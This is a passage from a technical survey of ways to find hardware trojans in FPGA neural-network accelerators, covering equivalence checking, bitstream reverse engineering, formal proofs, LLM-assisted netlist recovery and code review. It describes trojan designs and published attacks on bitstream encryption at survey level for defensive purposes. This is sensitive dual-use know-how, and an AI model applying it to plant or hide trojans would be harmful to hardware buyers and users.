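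Commercial checkers also exist for this step. Siemens promotes one in Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensure Equivalence Of Synthesizable C++/SystemC Designs Against Generated/Handwritten RTL*, and says it can guarantee a match between the C++ and the RTL. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested major commercial checkers on complicated designs they had generated and knew to be equivalent to very simple RTL. They found seven bugs that made a checker declare two different designs equivalent, and five less serious ones that left a checker unable to complete a valid proof. An attacker who knew of a bug that causes false passes could try to exploit it, so using a second checker from another firm is a sensible precaution for a high-stakes design.

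Another approach is to prove the HLS tool itself correct, so that nobody has to check each design. *Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis* (2021) presents Vericert, an HLS tool with a machine-checked proof that the hardware it generates behaves like the source C program. On a standard set of test programs, this hardware was about ten times slower than an ordinary HLS tool's, or about twice as slow when the programs contained no division. The twofold slowdown is more relevant to neural networks, which mostly multiply and add. But Vericert compiles C, whereas FINN and hls4ml generate C++, so a deployer can't simply swap it in.

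### What a successful proof leaves open

A proof of equivalence shows only that the implemented design matches the golden design, so it will not detect a trojan that a supplier hid in RTL used in the golden design.

An equivalence proof also misses the counter trojan in FINN, because the trojan is already in the generated C++. The deployer needs a reference from before that step. The easiest way to get one is to generate the C++ again with a trusted copy of the compiler on another computer. If the compiler gives the same output every time, an ordinary text comparison of the two versions will find the added lines.

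Functionally equivalent circuits can also differ in speed and power use. Cahill and colleagues point out that a malicious tool could place the parts of a block unnecessarily far apart, which would slow the circuit down without changing its logic. Their physical comparison would catch this, unlike their functional one.

Finally, a specification may leave some behaviour undefined. RTL can mark a value as "don't care" in situations that the designer expects never to matter, and the synthesis tool may then choose any value. A checker has to accept the tool's choice, because every choice meets the specification. Researchers have shown that malicious logic can use this freedom. A deployer with readable source can remove much of this freedom by giving every case a definite value, though this makes the circuit slightly larger. But in *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues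 showed that even a fully specified design can hide a trojan from equivalence checking, behind internal conditions that never affect its normal behaviour.

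## Can a deployer check the bitstream itself?

Most equivalence proofs stop at the netlist, but the chip loads a bitstream, which the vendor's tool generates afterwards. The trojan in *Malicious LUT*, by Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch, exploits this gap by using as its trigger a single four-input LUT that behaves differently in the bitstream than in the netlist. To find it by inspection, a deployer has to examine the bitstream.

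Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner exposed the trojan at bitstream level on Lattice's small iCE40 chips in *Proof-Carrying Hardware Versus the Stealthy Malicious LUT Hardware Trojan* (2019). In proof-carrying hardware, whoever produces a bitstream also supplies a proof that the circuit has an agreed property. The recipient checks the proof, which takes much less computation than finding it. This work shows that a commentator named Moyer, cited in Corbett's article on the attack for Engineers Australia, was too pessimistic about who could check a bitstream. Moyer thought that only a formal comparison between the design and the bitstream could catch the trojan, and that only the chip maker could build such a checker because the format is secret.

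### From configuration bits to a netlist

A bitstream contains headers, commands, checksums and a very long run of configuration bits. Vendors don't publish which bit controls which part of the chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes how researchers work out this mapping. They build a small design with the vendor's tools, save the bitstream, change one thing and save the new bitstream. If they changed only one LUT's truth table, the bits that differ between the two files (checksums aside) store that truth table. An FPGA repeats the same few kinds of block, so a pattern found in one block usually holds for others of the same kind.

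The open-source Project IceStorm has built a database of this kind for the iCE40 family, and Project X-Ray has done the same for AMD's 7-series chips. A deployer with a 7-series bitstream first runs X-Ray's software, which converts the file into a text list of the features it switches on. A second program, fasm2bels, turns the list into a Verilog netlist. A converter like this works out the connections by joining all the wire segments whose switches are on.

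The recovered netlist is complete enough to simulate but hard to read. A register named "class score 3" in the source appears as a few dozen unnamed flip-flops among thousands of others, and the module boundaries are lost. Only the names of the external pins can be restored, because the deployer can give fasm2bels the constraint file that assigned signals to pins.

Gaps in the database cause errors in the converted design. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) converted the bitstream of an iCE40 chip from an iPhone 7 and found 36 connections missing one end, which they later repaired by hand. Some configurations are also ambiguous. Karadağ and colleagues note that an unused element can look the same as one in its default setting, so the converter has to infer from the surrounding elements whether that element is in use.

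How much a deployer can recover depends on the chip.

| Chip family | What public tools and studies recover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice iCE40 | Whole netlists | Occasional missing connections; the chips are too small for most accelerators |
| AMD 7-series (PYNQ-Z1 board) | LUTs, flip-flops, small LUT memories, clock circuits, some block RAM | DSP blocks and built-in FIFO buffers |
| AMD UltraScale+ (ZCU104 board) | Contents of LUTs and block RAMs | Wiring |

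The last row matters most for neural networks, because AMD's DPU runs on UltraScale+ chips. Without the wiring, a deployer knows what each LUT computes but not which signals it computes on. In 2021, Cahill and colleagues mentioned Project U-Ray among the efforts to document larger chip families. Five years later, Karadağ and colleagues still name only X-Ray and IceStorm as usable public tools for recovering netlists, and say that neither is complete. Part of the reason is that Vivado, AMD's newer design software, doesn't let researchers set each element separately, as its predecessor ISE did.

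Several studies in the survey report 100% recovery, but one tested its method on a 3-bit adder and another on a single full adder, which adds two bits and a carry. Only two of the FPGA papers released an implementation that others could run.

*An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6* (Maló, November 2026) sets a better standard. Maló built a bit database for these two old AMD families by observing ISE's output, then wrote an independent program that generates bitstreams. For the same placed-and-routed design, its output matches ISE's byte for byte. The program does not write any feature whose bits Maló has not measured.

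Maló's purpose was to replace discontinued software, but the same idea could be used to check for trojans. A deployer could run one placed-and-routed design through both the vendor's bitstream writer and the independent one, then compare the files. Any change the vendor's tool made in this last step would show up as a difference. As far as the survey shows, no independent writer exists for the wiring of UltraScale+ chips.

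Even a full map of LUTs and wires leaves out part of the chip. According to ISI's *BRACE*, a project page from the Information Sciences Institute in California, FPGA vendors commonly build undisclosed functions into their hard-wired blocks for self-testing, prototyping or hiding design errors. Some configuration bits may therefore control functions that no public document mentions. A strict deployer would reject any file that sets a bit the database can't explain.

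### Comparing element by element

A deployer with a recovered netlist can compare it with the synthesised one. Cahill and colleagues used a commercial solver for this, but it sometimes failed to finish on altered designs. McKendrick and colleagues avoid the solver by transforming the synthesised netlist until it should match the circuit on the chip element for element, then checking that it does. Their tool works on AMD's 7-series chips and has three steps.

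First, a script reads Vivado's record of the finished layout and makes the same harmless changes to the synthesised netlist that Vivado made during placement and routing. For example, if the netlist contains a two-input LUT, the script replaces it with a six-input LUT, the only kind on the chip, and repeats the four-entry truth table 16 times to fill 64 entries. If Vivado swapped the two inputs, the script reorders the table to match. For a LUT that computes "A and not B", the outputs for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 change from 0, 0, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 0, 0. The script also adds the LUTs that Vivado uses to pass a signal along or produce a constant, since these appear in the bitstream too.

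In the second step, the tool pairs the elements of the two netlists. For each element in the reworked netlist, it lists all the recovered elements of the same type with the same settings. Suppose the design has two LUTs that both compute an AND, one driving the output pin "valid" and the other feeding a flip-flop. The recovered netlist also has two AND LUTs, but their names are meaningless, so at first each could match either LUT in the design. The deployer knows which pin is "valid", and only one recovered LUT drives it. The tool pairs that LUT with the one that drives "valid" in the reworked netlist, which leaves one candidate for the other. Each pairing also identifies the wires attached to the element, which narrows the choice for its neighbours. If an element has no candidates left, the tool reports that the designs differ.

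The third step goes through all the pairs again and confirms that their settings are identical and that matching pins connect to matching wires.

#### Whom this approach still trusts

The script depends on layout information from Vivado, the tool under suspicion. But the script makes only changes that preserve the circuit's function, so if the layout information is false, the reworked netlist won't match the bitstream, which causes a false alarm rather than a missed trojan.

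The one real weakness is that the published version uses Vivado to convert the reworked netlist into Verilog before the comparison. A compromised Vivado could, in principle, add the same trojan to the reference at that point. McKendrick and colleagues say that a production version should use a trusted tool for the conversion.

The reference also starts as a synthesised netlist, so the check can't detect anything the synthesiser added. The deployer has to synthesise the design with a tool it trusts, or prove separately that the netlist matches the RTL.

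#### Results

McKendrick and colleagues validated 42 designs for an AMD Artix-7 chip, most of them small open-source circuits such as processors, serial ports and encryption cores. The largest, an image-processing circuit called stereovision1, has 13,164 LUTs and 11,588 flip-flops. The comparison took just under four minutes on a desktop computer, using a Python program written with little attention to speed.

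They then tested for misses by altering each design 100 times, either flipping one bit in a LUT or swapping the sources of two connections. The tool caught all 4,200 alterations. This is strong evidence that the comparison works, but weaker evidence that the conversion does, because the researchers altered the recovered netlist rather than the bitstream. If fasm2bels missed a feature of the bitstream, the comparison would not include it.

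Another 13 of the 55 designs (24%) failed, even though McKendrick and colleagues had avoided or disabled unsupported features where they could. They also found that larger designs were more likely to run into an unsupported feature. A bug in the program that reads netlists caused five of the 13 failures, X-Ray caused one, and fasm2bels produced an incorrect netlist for the other seven. The researchers blame third-party tools, which is a fair account of their own method, but a deployer needs every tool in the chain to work.

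### What happens with an accelerator

The two FINN accelerators from the FINN-Tro experiment are reasonable candidates for this check. They use no DSP blocks, and their chip is from the 7-series generation, which X-Ray covers. The digit-reading network is about the size of stereovision1.

In the worst case, the matching time grows with the square of the design's size, because each pass examines every unmatched element and might match only one. The estimates below assume this quadratic growth and scale up the time for stereovision1, using the number of LUTs as the measure of size.

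| Accelerator | LUTs | Estimated matching time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINN, digit network | 13,743 | 4 minutes | Heavy use of block RAM |
| FINN, CIFAR-10 network | About 25,500 | 15 minutes | Heavy use of block RAM |
| AMD's DPU, as built by Warnecke and colleagues | 37,379 | 32 minutes | DSP blocks, and a chip whose wiring no public tool fully decodes |

Counting flip-flops as well as LUTs raises the estimate to about seven minutes for the digit network and an hour and three quarters for the DPU. The true times might be shorter, because matching time grew more slowly than quadratically between two of the validated designs. Stereovision1 has 3.6 times as many elements as an encryption circuit called aes128 and took 5.5 times as long to match, compared with the 13 times that quadratic growth would predict. Either way, computing time is not the obstacle to checking an accelerator.

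Block RAM is a bigger worry, because X-Ray and fasm2bels only partly support it. Only two of the 42 validated designs contain any, but one of them, aes128, has 86 block RAMs and passed, so validation might work for other memory-heavy designs. FINN's buffers between layers probably also use LUTs as small memories or shift registers, which only four of the validated designs do. Nobody appears to have published a result for a FINN accelerator, and we would learn more from trying one than from any estimate.

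For a FINN design, the check also has to cover the memory contents. The weights are part of the bitstream, so an attacker who edited the file could alter the network's behaviour without changing any logic.

Bitstream checking does not yet work for accelerators that multiply in DSP blocks. McKendrick and colleagues told Vivado to avoid unsupported blocks where possible. A deployer with the source could do the same, but Vivado would then build each multiplier from ordinary LUTs. An 8-bit multiplier takes dozens of LUTs, so an accelerator with a thousand multipliers would grow by tens of thousands of LUTs and might no longer fit on its chip. Networks with one-bit or two-bit weights avoid the problem.

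Another limit is that the comparison covers only the circuitry between the design's inputs and outputs. McKendrick and colleagues do not look for what they call floating circuitry, which connects to neither. Their examples are short circuits and ring oscillators, which are loops of logic that switch continuously and draw power. A hidden voltage sensor like those that can reveal an accelerator's answers might also count as floating if it has its own way of getting the readings out. Other researchers have built scanners for malicious oscillators in UltraScale+ bitstreams. A simpler precaution is to list every recovered element that has no match in the reference and ask what it is for.

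A comparison that finds no differences should not replace tests on the configured chip, because *Malicious Routing* (Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner, 2021) presents an attack aimed at bitstream-level verification.

### A commercial check that skips the reverse engineering

A deployer that doesn't want to depend on unfinished open-source databases can buy a commercial tool instead. Graf Research's *User-driven verification of FPGA bitstreams* describes PV-Bit, which compares a bitstream with the placed-and-routed netlist that the vendor's tool exports for simulation, then gives the user a report. The company says it used its relationships with FPGA vendors and a patented technique to build PV-Bit, and that the software does the comparison without reverse-engineering the bitstream.

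PV-Bit covers only the last step, so the deployer still needs a commercial equivalence checker to compare the placed-and-routed netlist with the source. Together, the two checks would cover the whole path from RTL to bitstream, and Graf Research presents the combination as a way to meet US government guidance on FPGA assurance.

All of this is the seller's own account. Graf Research does not give a list of supported chips, the largest design, running times or results from altered bitstreams. McKendrick and colleagues report these, which makes their work easy to judge. A buyer should ask Graf Research for them, and in particular whether DSP blocks and block RAM contents are covered.

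The deployer should also ask how much of the comparison depends on software or data from the chip vendor. A checker built with the vendor's help is fine if the deployer suspects that an intruder changed one copy of Vivado, but it may not be independent enough if the deployer suspects the vendor. The checker is available online or as a download, and a deployer with a confidential design will probably prefer the download.

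### Encrypted bitstreams

Many FPGAs can store a key and accept encrypted bitstreams, which protects a design from being copied. A deployer that builds its own bitstream can check the file before encrypting it. But if the supplier has already set the board's key and provides only an encrypted file, the buyer can't convert the file to a netlist without the supplier's help.

Researchers have often defeated this protection. Karadağ and colleagues list attacks that recover keys from power use or electromagnetic radiation, optical attacks on the chip, and attacks that exploit errors in vendors' implementations of the encryption. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) reports a full break for AMD's 7-series chips, which the researchers disclosed to the manufacturer in September 2019. Because the flaw is in the silicon, no update can repair chips already in use.

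Breaking the encryption lets a buyer, in theory, read a file that the supplier meant to keep closed, but it also helps an attacker alter the bitstream after delivery. An encrypted file on a 7-series chip is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it. Karadağ and colleagues add that vendors' licences try to forbid any bitstream analysis, so a buyer should take legal advice before decoding a purchased design, encrypted or not.

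### Reading a recovered netlist with nothing to compare it with

All the comparisons above need a clean reference. A buyer in position D has none and can only convert the bitstream and try to understand the result. Klix and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and several partner institutions, give the fullest public account of this process.

Their target was the FPGA in the iPhone 7, named Maggie in Apple's firmware. They wanted to measure how much effort it takes to steal a design, but looking for a trojan involves much the same work. The bitstream came with Apple's publicly available firmware, and the chip doesn't support encryption. The recovered netlist had 5,046 elements, including 3,241 LUTs, 1,342 flip-flops, 18 block RAMs and four DSP blocks. It had about a quarter as many LUTs as the digit-reading accelerator.

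The researchers began by simplifying the netlist, replacing LUTs with basic gates and removing duplicates. Adders and counters on an FPGA use special carry elements linked in a chain, so they located the chains, guessed what each one computed, and used a solver to confirm the guess. Software grouped flip-flops into registers when they shared control signals and neighbours. Where the bit order was known, such as at the inputs of an adder, the researchers used it to work out the order in connected registers. They assigned 4,570 of the 5,496 gates left after simplification, or 83%, to some structure.

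These methods worked poorly on the control logic, which decides what the circuit does at each moment. Its state machines were so interwoven that the researchers often couldn't separate them even by hand. Instead, they put a small adapter board between the chip and the phone, recorded the real signals, and replayed them in a simulation of the netlist. This showed which operations the four DSP blocks carried out and in what order. They wrote the operations as a Python program and gave it to a signal-processing expert, who recognised it as a controller for the phone's vibration motor.

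The whole study took months, much of it spent writing tools. With those tools, a second study on a signal-processing circuit of about 1,000 elements took only a few days, and software assigned more than 95% of the gates to structures automatically. The researchers published their methods as additions to HAL, an open-source program for analysing netlists described in *HAL* (2025). The methods worked better on signal-processing circuits than on processors, because arithmetic leaves more regular patterns. They should work better on neural network accelerators too, because these contain rows of identical multiply-add units.

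The approach is, however, poorly suited to finding a trojan. A trigger is a comparator, a counter or a small state machine, so it belongs to the control logic that Klix and colleagues couldn't analyse automatically. A simulation with recorded signals covers only the states that the circuit reached during the recording, so a trojan that was dormant then stays dormant in the simulation. The researchers had also learned what they wanted to know about Maggie with 926 of its gates still unassigned, which is ample room for a payload that forces one neuron to fire. Such a payload took 62 LUTs on a real accelerator. Somebody looking for a trojan would have to explain every gate, which is a much bigger job than finding out what the circuit is for.

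#### Language models as readers

Large language models can now do part of this reading. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) presents LOCA, a system that turns an anonymous netlist into readable RTL. The paper describes it as an attack, because someone who can read a design can also steal it or insert a trojan, but a deployer could use it for inspection.

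LOCA first sorts the flip-flops into groups that probably form one register, and extracts the logic that determines each group's next value. An AI agent rewrites each piece as compact RTL. A formal checker then either proves that the new version behaves like the original gates or returns an input for which they differ. If they differ, the agent can retry up to twice, after which the original gates stay in place. Other agents combine the pieces and remove repetition, with a proof after every step and a final one for the whole design.

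A proof alone doesn't show that the result is readable, since an exact copy of the gates would pass. Efe and colleagues therefore count the Boolean operators in both versions and define

R = 1 − (operators in the new RTL ÷ operators in the netlist).

A copy of the gates scores 0%, and a design whose chains of XOR and AND gates have all become expressions like "counter + 1" scores 100%. A run counts as a success if the proof holds and R is above 60%.

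They tried 21 combinations of a model and a design. LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of them, and giving the model the whole netlist at once succeeded on six. Across all attempts, LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 and the whole-netlist method in 7 of 152. With the cheapest model, the median run cost less than a dollar. The largest design the final version recovered has 4,909 gates, and it succeeded in one run of four. An earlier version recovered a simplified Intel 80386 processor with 20,794 gates in one run of two, at a median cost of about $25.

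Unlike a simulation with recorded signals, the proofs require the readable RTL to produce the same outputs as the netlist after a reset for every possible sequence of inputs. If the netlist contains a trigger that can change an output, the RTL must contain it too, and a reviewer has far fewer lines to search there.

One of the experiments is close to a trojan hunt. Efe and colleagues protected three circuits with an added state machine that holds the design in reset until it receives a secret input sequence. Like a trojan's trigger, the added logic recognises a rare sequence and then changes what the circuit does. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, to find the sequence in the raw netlist, and it succeeded in 52 of 60 replies. A random guess would succeed at most 1 time in 14 for one variant and 1 time in 254 for the others.

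This is encouraging, but the model was told that there was a sequence to find, and the three circuits had only 43, 105 and 882 gates before the researchers added the state machine. Someone inspecting a purchased accelerator doesn't know whether it contains a trojan, so they have to consider both misses and false alarms, which this experiment did not measure.

The final proof compares only outputs, so it would still succeed if the clean-up agents deleted a hidden circuit that never affects an output, such as a voltage sensor or a circuit that wastes energy. A deployer worried about leaks should read the individual pieces from before the clean-up as well as the cleaned-up result.

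Efe and colleagues did not start from a bitstream either. Their netlists consist of simple gates with a single clock, so a deployer would first have to convert the LUTs to gates. This step is routine, and Klix and colleagues did it with the open-source synthesis tool Yosys. The digit-reading accelerator would probably come to tens of thousands of gates, more than any design the final version of LOCA has recovered. However, the accelerator's layers repeat the same structure many times, so it might be easier to divide than a processor. Its block RAMs and the DSP blocks of a larger accelerator would need separate treatment because they are not made of gates.

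## What can be checked when a purchased core has no trusted reference?

Equivalence checking can't help a buyer who suspects the supplier, because a trojan in the purchased source is also in the bitstream and the two match. A buyer who can read the source (position B) can instead prove that the core obeys rules that any trojan-free accelerator should satisfy, compare the core with a specification the buyer writes, or have engineers read the code.

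### Rules about where data may travel

A property is an exact statement about a circuit, such as "the output never changes during a reset". A property checker either proves that the statement holds for every input sequence or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence that breaks it.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, used this method on an accelerator that classifies MNIST digits. They built five trojans with the same kind of trigger, which fired after a particular sequence of inputs followed by a set number of clock cycles. The trigger never fired during seven days of simulation with randomly chosen images. They then fired it deliberately and tested each version on 5,000 images.

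| Trojan | Accuracy once triggered |
|---|---|
| None | 99.64% |
| Replaces one of nine pixel inputs to the convolution unit | 96.96% |
| Replaces five pixel inputs | 45.42% |
| Replaces all nine pixel inputs | 11.4% |
| Replaces the weights | 6.32% |
| Copies weights and biases to an output | 99.64% |

Chen and colleagues wrote two rules for JasperGold, a property checker from Cadence. Pixels and weights may reach the convolution unit only from the on-chip memory that stores them, and weights may leave that memory only through the convolution unit. The first four trojans break the first rule and the leak breaks the second. JasperGold found all five, in 0.3 seconds on average.

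The contrast between seven days and 0.3 seconds makes the method look better than it is. The checker presumably finished so quickly because it only had to find a forbidden connection. Chen and colleagues also wrote properties for the arithmetic in each module, but they don't report separate times for checking those, and arithmetic is usually the slow part to check. The people who wrote the rules had also built the trojans, so they knew which connections to forbid. FINN's counter trojan would break neither rule, because it acts after every pixel and weight has taken its proper route.

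*Empirical study on security verification and assessment of neural network accelerator* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, presents six trojans that add less than 1.5% to the circuit. It again uses formal verification to find them, and adds a risk assessment to help designers decide which security checks to run first. The leaking trojans now encode the stolen data in the accelerator's output. If an attacker put the encoder inside the convolution unit, the weights would pass through that unit before reaching the output, and the second rule would probably hold despite the leak. The buyer would then need a stricter rule, such as one that fixes the exact value of the output.

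### Comparing the core with itself

Counters call for a different rule, that nothing left over from one inference may affect the result of a later one. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves a rule of this kind without a trusted version of the circuit, for accelerators whose answer to one input doesn't depend on earlier or later inputs.

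The checker gives two copies of the core the same inputs but can start each copy in any state. A starting state represents a history of earlier inputs, so one copy can start with the trojan about to fire and the other with it dormant. If the copies then differ in any register or output that the inputs can affect, the proof fails and the counterexample shows where they differ. As in equivalence checking, a trojan with a longer trigger counter is no harder to detect.

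To keep each proof small, the method advances one clock tick at a time. It finds every register and output that the inputs can affect within one tick and proves that these match in the two copies. It then assumes that they match, proves the same for whatever they can affect one tick later, and continues until it finds nothing new. Any remaining registers and outputs can't depend on the inputs, so an engineer has to inspect them. One battery-draining trojan was found only in this last step.

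Duque Antón and colleagues tried the method on encryption cores from Trust-Hub, a public collection of trojaned circuits. It found all 28 trojans they tested, and each proof took one to three seconds. One of these trojans waits for four particular inputs in the right order, then shifts bits derived from the secret key through a register so that an attacker can read them from the power consumption. The encrypted output stays correct, but the register's contents differ between the two copies. Clean AES cores produced no false alarms, and clean RSA cores produced two that the researchers could dismiss. They left out three trojans whose trigger is a simple pattern in the current input.

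#### Adapting it to a neural network

A neural network accelerator is harder to check than these cores because its normal operation requires it to hold state. If the checker can choose any starting state, it will give the two copies different weights and report a difference that has nothing to do with a trojan. The buyer therefore has to assume that the weights match and prove separately that no inference changes them. The buyer can also assume that the counters tracking position within an image match at the start of the image, if it proves that they return to their starting values by the end, a proof that fails for a counter that adds one per image.

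Each assumption could hide a trojan. A buyer who exempts registers just to silence alarms may well exempt the trojan's counter too. The proofs would probably also take longer than a few seconds, because an image enters the accelerator over many clock cycles and both copies must receive the same whole image. The method is poorly suited to recurrent networks because their outputs depend on earlier inputs by design.

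For the FINN counter trojan, the checker could start one copy with the counter at four and the other at zero. Both copies then read the same image. Only the first raises the score of class 3, so the proof fails.

For the DPU trojan by Warnecke and colleagues, the result depends on how the replacement weights get into the core. If someone can load them after delivery, one copy can start with the trojan's memory empty and the other with it full. The same load instruction then puts different weights into each copy, and the proof fails. This would expose the trojan even before anyone had loaded the weights. But if the replacement weights are fixed in the circuit, as they were in the researchers' experiment, both copies contain the same ones and the proof succeeds despite the trojan.

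A rule about the weights would catch both versions. It requires the bytes that the load unit writes into on-chip memory to equal the bytes that external memory delivered. The checker can choose any address, so the buyer doesn't need to know which network the attacker targeted.

The next table gives the results I would expect from the way each trojan works.

| Trojan | Nothing survives between inferences | Weights arrive unchanged | Outputs match a full arithmetic specification |
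|---|---|---|---|
| Counter that changes class scores | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| DPU trojan, replacement weights loaded later | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| DPU trojan, replacement weights built in | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Pattern in the current image changes the class | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Counter that starts a leak through a spare output | Caught | Missed | Missed |

The fourth row shows that a core can contain a trojan even if its output provably depends only on the current input and weights. A core that outputs "right of way" whenever a yellow square appears in the image satisfies this property, because the wrong output still depends only on the image.

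#### Trojans that nobody imagined

Property checking against a list of forbidden behaviours, such as the two rules about data routes, can miss a trojan that nobody thought to write a property for. This is much less of a problem for the two-copy proof, which doesn't require anyone to describe the payload. Duque Antón and colleagues argue that there are only three possibilities. If the payload changes a register or output that the inputs can reach, the proof fails. If it changes only registers or outputs that the inputs can't reach, those registers or outputs appear in the list for inspection. If it changes neither, it has no effect on security that is visible in the RTL.

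That argument covers triggers that depend on history, whatever the payload. It doesn't cover triggers that respond only to the current input, or effects that exist only below the RTL, such as an analog trigger. To detect a trigger pattern in the current image, the buyer needs a specification of the correct output, but still doesn't have to guess what a trojan might do.

### Writing a specification of the arithmetic

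Hallman, Landoll and colleagues, in *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance*, note that an independent, complete and trusted model of a core could be used to prove that it contains no functional trojan. They add that such models rarely exist, except for a few critical designs such as RISC-V processors, and may cost a lot to write. Neural network accelerators have an advantage over most circuits because the quantised network already defines the correct output for every input. The buyer still has to specify when inputs arrive, when outputs are valid and what each configuration setting does, which is a lot of work for a configurable accelerator. Satish, in *Challenges of Formal Verification on Deep learning Hardware accelerator*, describes the difficulties of formally verifying one at Intel.

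The buyer can check the arithmetic itself with polynomials, as Hofstadler and colleagues did for multipliers. *Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra* (Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra, 2017) uses them to find which gates belong to a trojan. The method cuts the circuit at its flip-flops and checks each piece against its own polynomial. As with the multipliers, a remainder of zero means the piece is correct.

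In their worked example, an output Z should equal 1 − pB, where p and B are one-bit signals. The trojaned version leaves a remainder that simplifies to −pAC(1 − q)(1 − B). This remainder is nonzero only when p, A and C are 1 and q and B are 0, which is the exact condition that triggers the trojan.

The method then refines its list of suspect gates. It removes any gate in a failed piece that also helps to build a correct piece, and it adds gates that no piece uses. On seven test circuits with 310 to 70,162 gates, the final list contained every trojan gate and at most 17 others. Run times ranged from 0.67 to 38.97 seconds. Formality, a commercial equivalence checker, reported nothing for the largest circuit.

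In these experiments the specification came from a trojan-free version of each circuit, which the buyer of a core doesn't have. The method is still useful for an accelerator because the buyer can write the polynomial for a multiply-add unit from its formula. If the unit adds a × w to a running total, then out − total − a × w must be zero, with each number written as a sum of its bits times powers of two. Suppose a trojan flips the lowest output bit whenever its trigger signal t is 1. If the correct bit is b, the output bit becomes b + t − 2bt, and the expression leaves a remainder of t(1 − 2b) instead of zero. This is 1 or −1 whenever t is 1, so the proof fails however rarely the trigger is active. An accelerator repeats the same unit many times, so the buyer can reuse one specification for every copy.

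Farahmandi and colleagues assume matching flip-flops and no retiming, but designers often put registers inside a multiplier to make it faster. A DSP block has no visible gates to turn into polynomials, so the buyer has to accept the vendor's description and check the block's settings and connections.

The proof also covers only the units that do the sums. A proof about individual units would miss Hou and colleagues' trojan, which sends one group's correct sum to the wrong group. Rounding, activation functions and choosing the highest score involve comparisons, which don't reduce to short polynomials. Sun and colleagues did the most damage with trojans in the activation and classification units, so proving only the multiplications checks most of the circuit's arithmetic but not its most sensitive parts.

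### Having engineers read the source

The US National Security Agency (NSA) publishes guidance for defence programmes that use FPGAs, and it treats a compromised core from an outside supplier as a threat of its own. It sorts systems into three levels of assurance. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024) covers level 1, and NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023) covers level 3, for systems whose failure would cause extremely grave harm. The steps for a purchased core are similar at both levels:

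1. Buy the core from an authorised vendor.
2. Accept it only as source code that a person can read, with no obfuscation. Level 3 also rules out encryption explicitly.
3. Compare the package's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one the vendor signed.
4. Put the core and its hash into version control immediately, so that any later change will show.
5. Examine the core for malicious functions.

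The first four steps establish that the engineers are reading exactly what the vendor shipped. Only the fifth step can find a trojan that the vendor put there. At level 1, the engineers follow a separate document, the *Third-Party IP Review Process*. At level 3, two people with security clearances do the review, unless a government centre has already reviewed the complete package. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists versions of the process for all three levels, published between December 2022 and June 2023. The summary of the level 2 version that Roza (2023) posted in *NSA DoD Microelectronics* adds that whoever wants the review must obtain any rights needed to perform it, so a buyer should settle those rights in the purchase contract.

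#### How much there is to read

Reading a core's code takes far more effort if a program generated it. *Evaluating Capabilities for Assurance of Third Party Intellectual Property* (Kammler, 2021), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, compares how many bits of stored state one line of code describes. A handwritten Ethernet controller had 28 bits per line, while the generated code of a RISC-V processor had 0.4. At those rates, the 20,012 flip-flops of the digit-reading accelerator would correspond to about 700 lines of handwritten code or 50,000 lines of generated code. Two designs are only a rough guide, but RTL from an HLS tool belongs with the generated code. A buyer should also ask for the C++, review that, and use an equivalence checker to test whether the RTL matches it.

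Automatic scanners can direct reviewers to suspicious code. Hallman and colleagues, from the tool maker OneSpin and the Aerospace Corporation, tried one on 90 designs. It looks for patterns such as a counter that activates a function when it reaches a set value, or a particular sequence of data that affects control logic. Most of the runs they list took less than half an hour, and the slowest took 11 hours. Across all the designs, the scanner raised fewer than 100 false alarms about triggers, a manageable number.

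The scanner missed the trojans in ten designs, though, and those misses matter more than the total suggests. Engineers at the Aerospace Corporation wrote nine new trojans for the evaluation, and the results table shows that the scanner caught only one. It did much better on trojans from the public Trust-Hub collection. The missed triggers counted ordinary control events, as trojan-free circuits commonly do. FINN's counter trojan counts images, so the scanner would probably miss it too, but the two-copy proof should catch it.

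Kammler ran OneSpin's automatic checks on a RISC-V platform at three levels of effort, which took 20 minutes, 3 hours 13 minutes, and 36 hours 50 minutes. Kammler concludes that automatic checks save time but shouldn't determine when a review is finished. The reviewers became more effective as they got to know the design, but they didn't always have time to do so. This is a reason for buyers to hire people who have reviewed accelerators before.

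### What is left for an encrypted core

AMD's encrypted DPU would fail the second step of the NSA's list. Kammler's evaluation also requires an unencrypted core. A defence programme can refuse an encrypted core, but an ordinary customer who wants a DPU has no readable version to choose.

That customer can still compare outputs with the golden model before installation and check results in service. Neither check finds a leak that leaves the answers correct. The customer could ask the supplier to show the source to an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory could run the proofs and read the code, but the customer would have to trust the laboratory and confirm that it received the same core the laboratory examined.

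A buyer could also run the two-copy proof on a netlist recovered from the finished bitstream. The proof needs no trusted version, so losing the original names matters less than it does for an equivalence check. The buyer would still have to work out which memories hold weights and which registers track the position in an image, because the proof relies on assumptions about them. Duque Antón and colleagues worked only on RTL, so they didn't test this. It also can't currently be done for the DPU on UltraScale+ chips, because public tools can't recover their wiring.

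## Does unused or never-exercised logic give a trojan away?

The proofs described above require someone to write rules or a specification. Looking for logic that the accelerator doesn't seem to need takes less work. Researchers use "unused" in two ways. Some checks look for more LUTs, registers or memories than the design should occupy, or for elements connected to nothing. Others look for parts of the design that never did anything while the tests ran. The difference matters to a deployer because a dormant trojan occupies connected LUTs, so it adds to the design's size even if no test has ever made it act.

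### Does the design take up too much of the chip?

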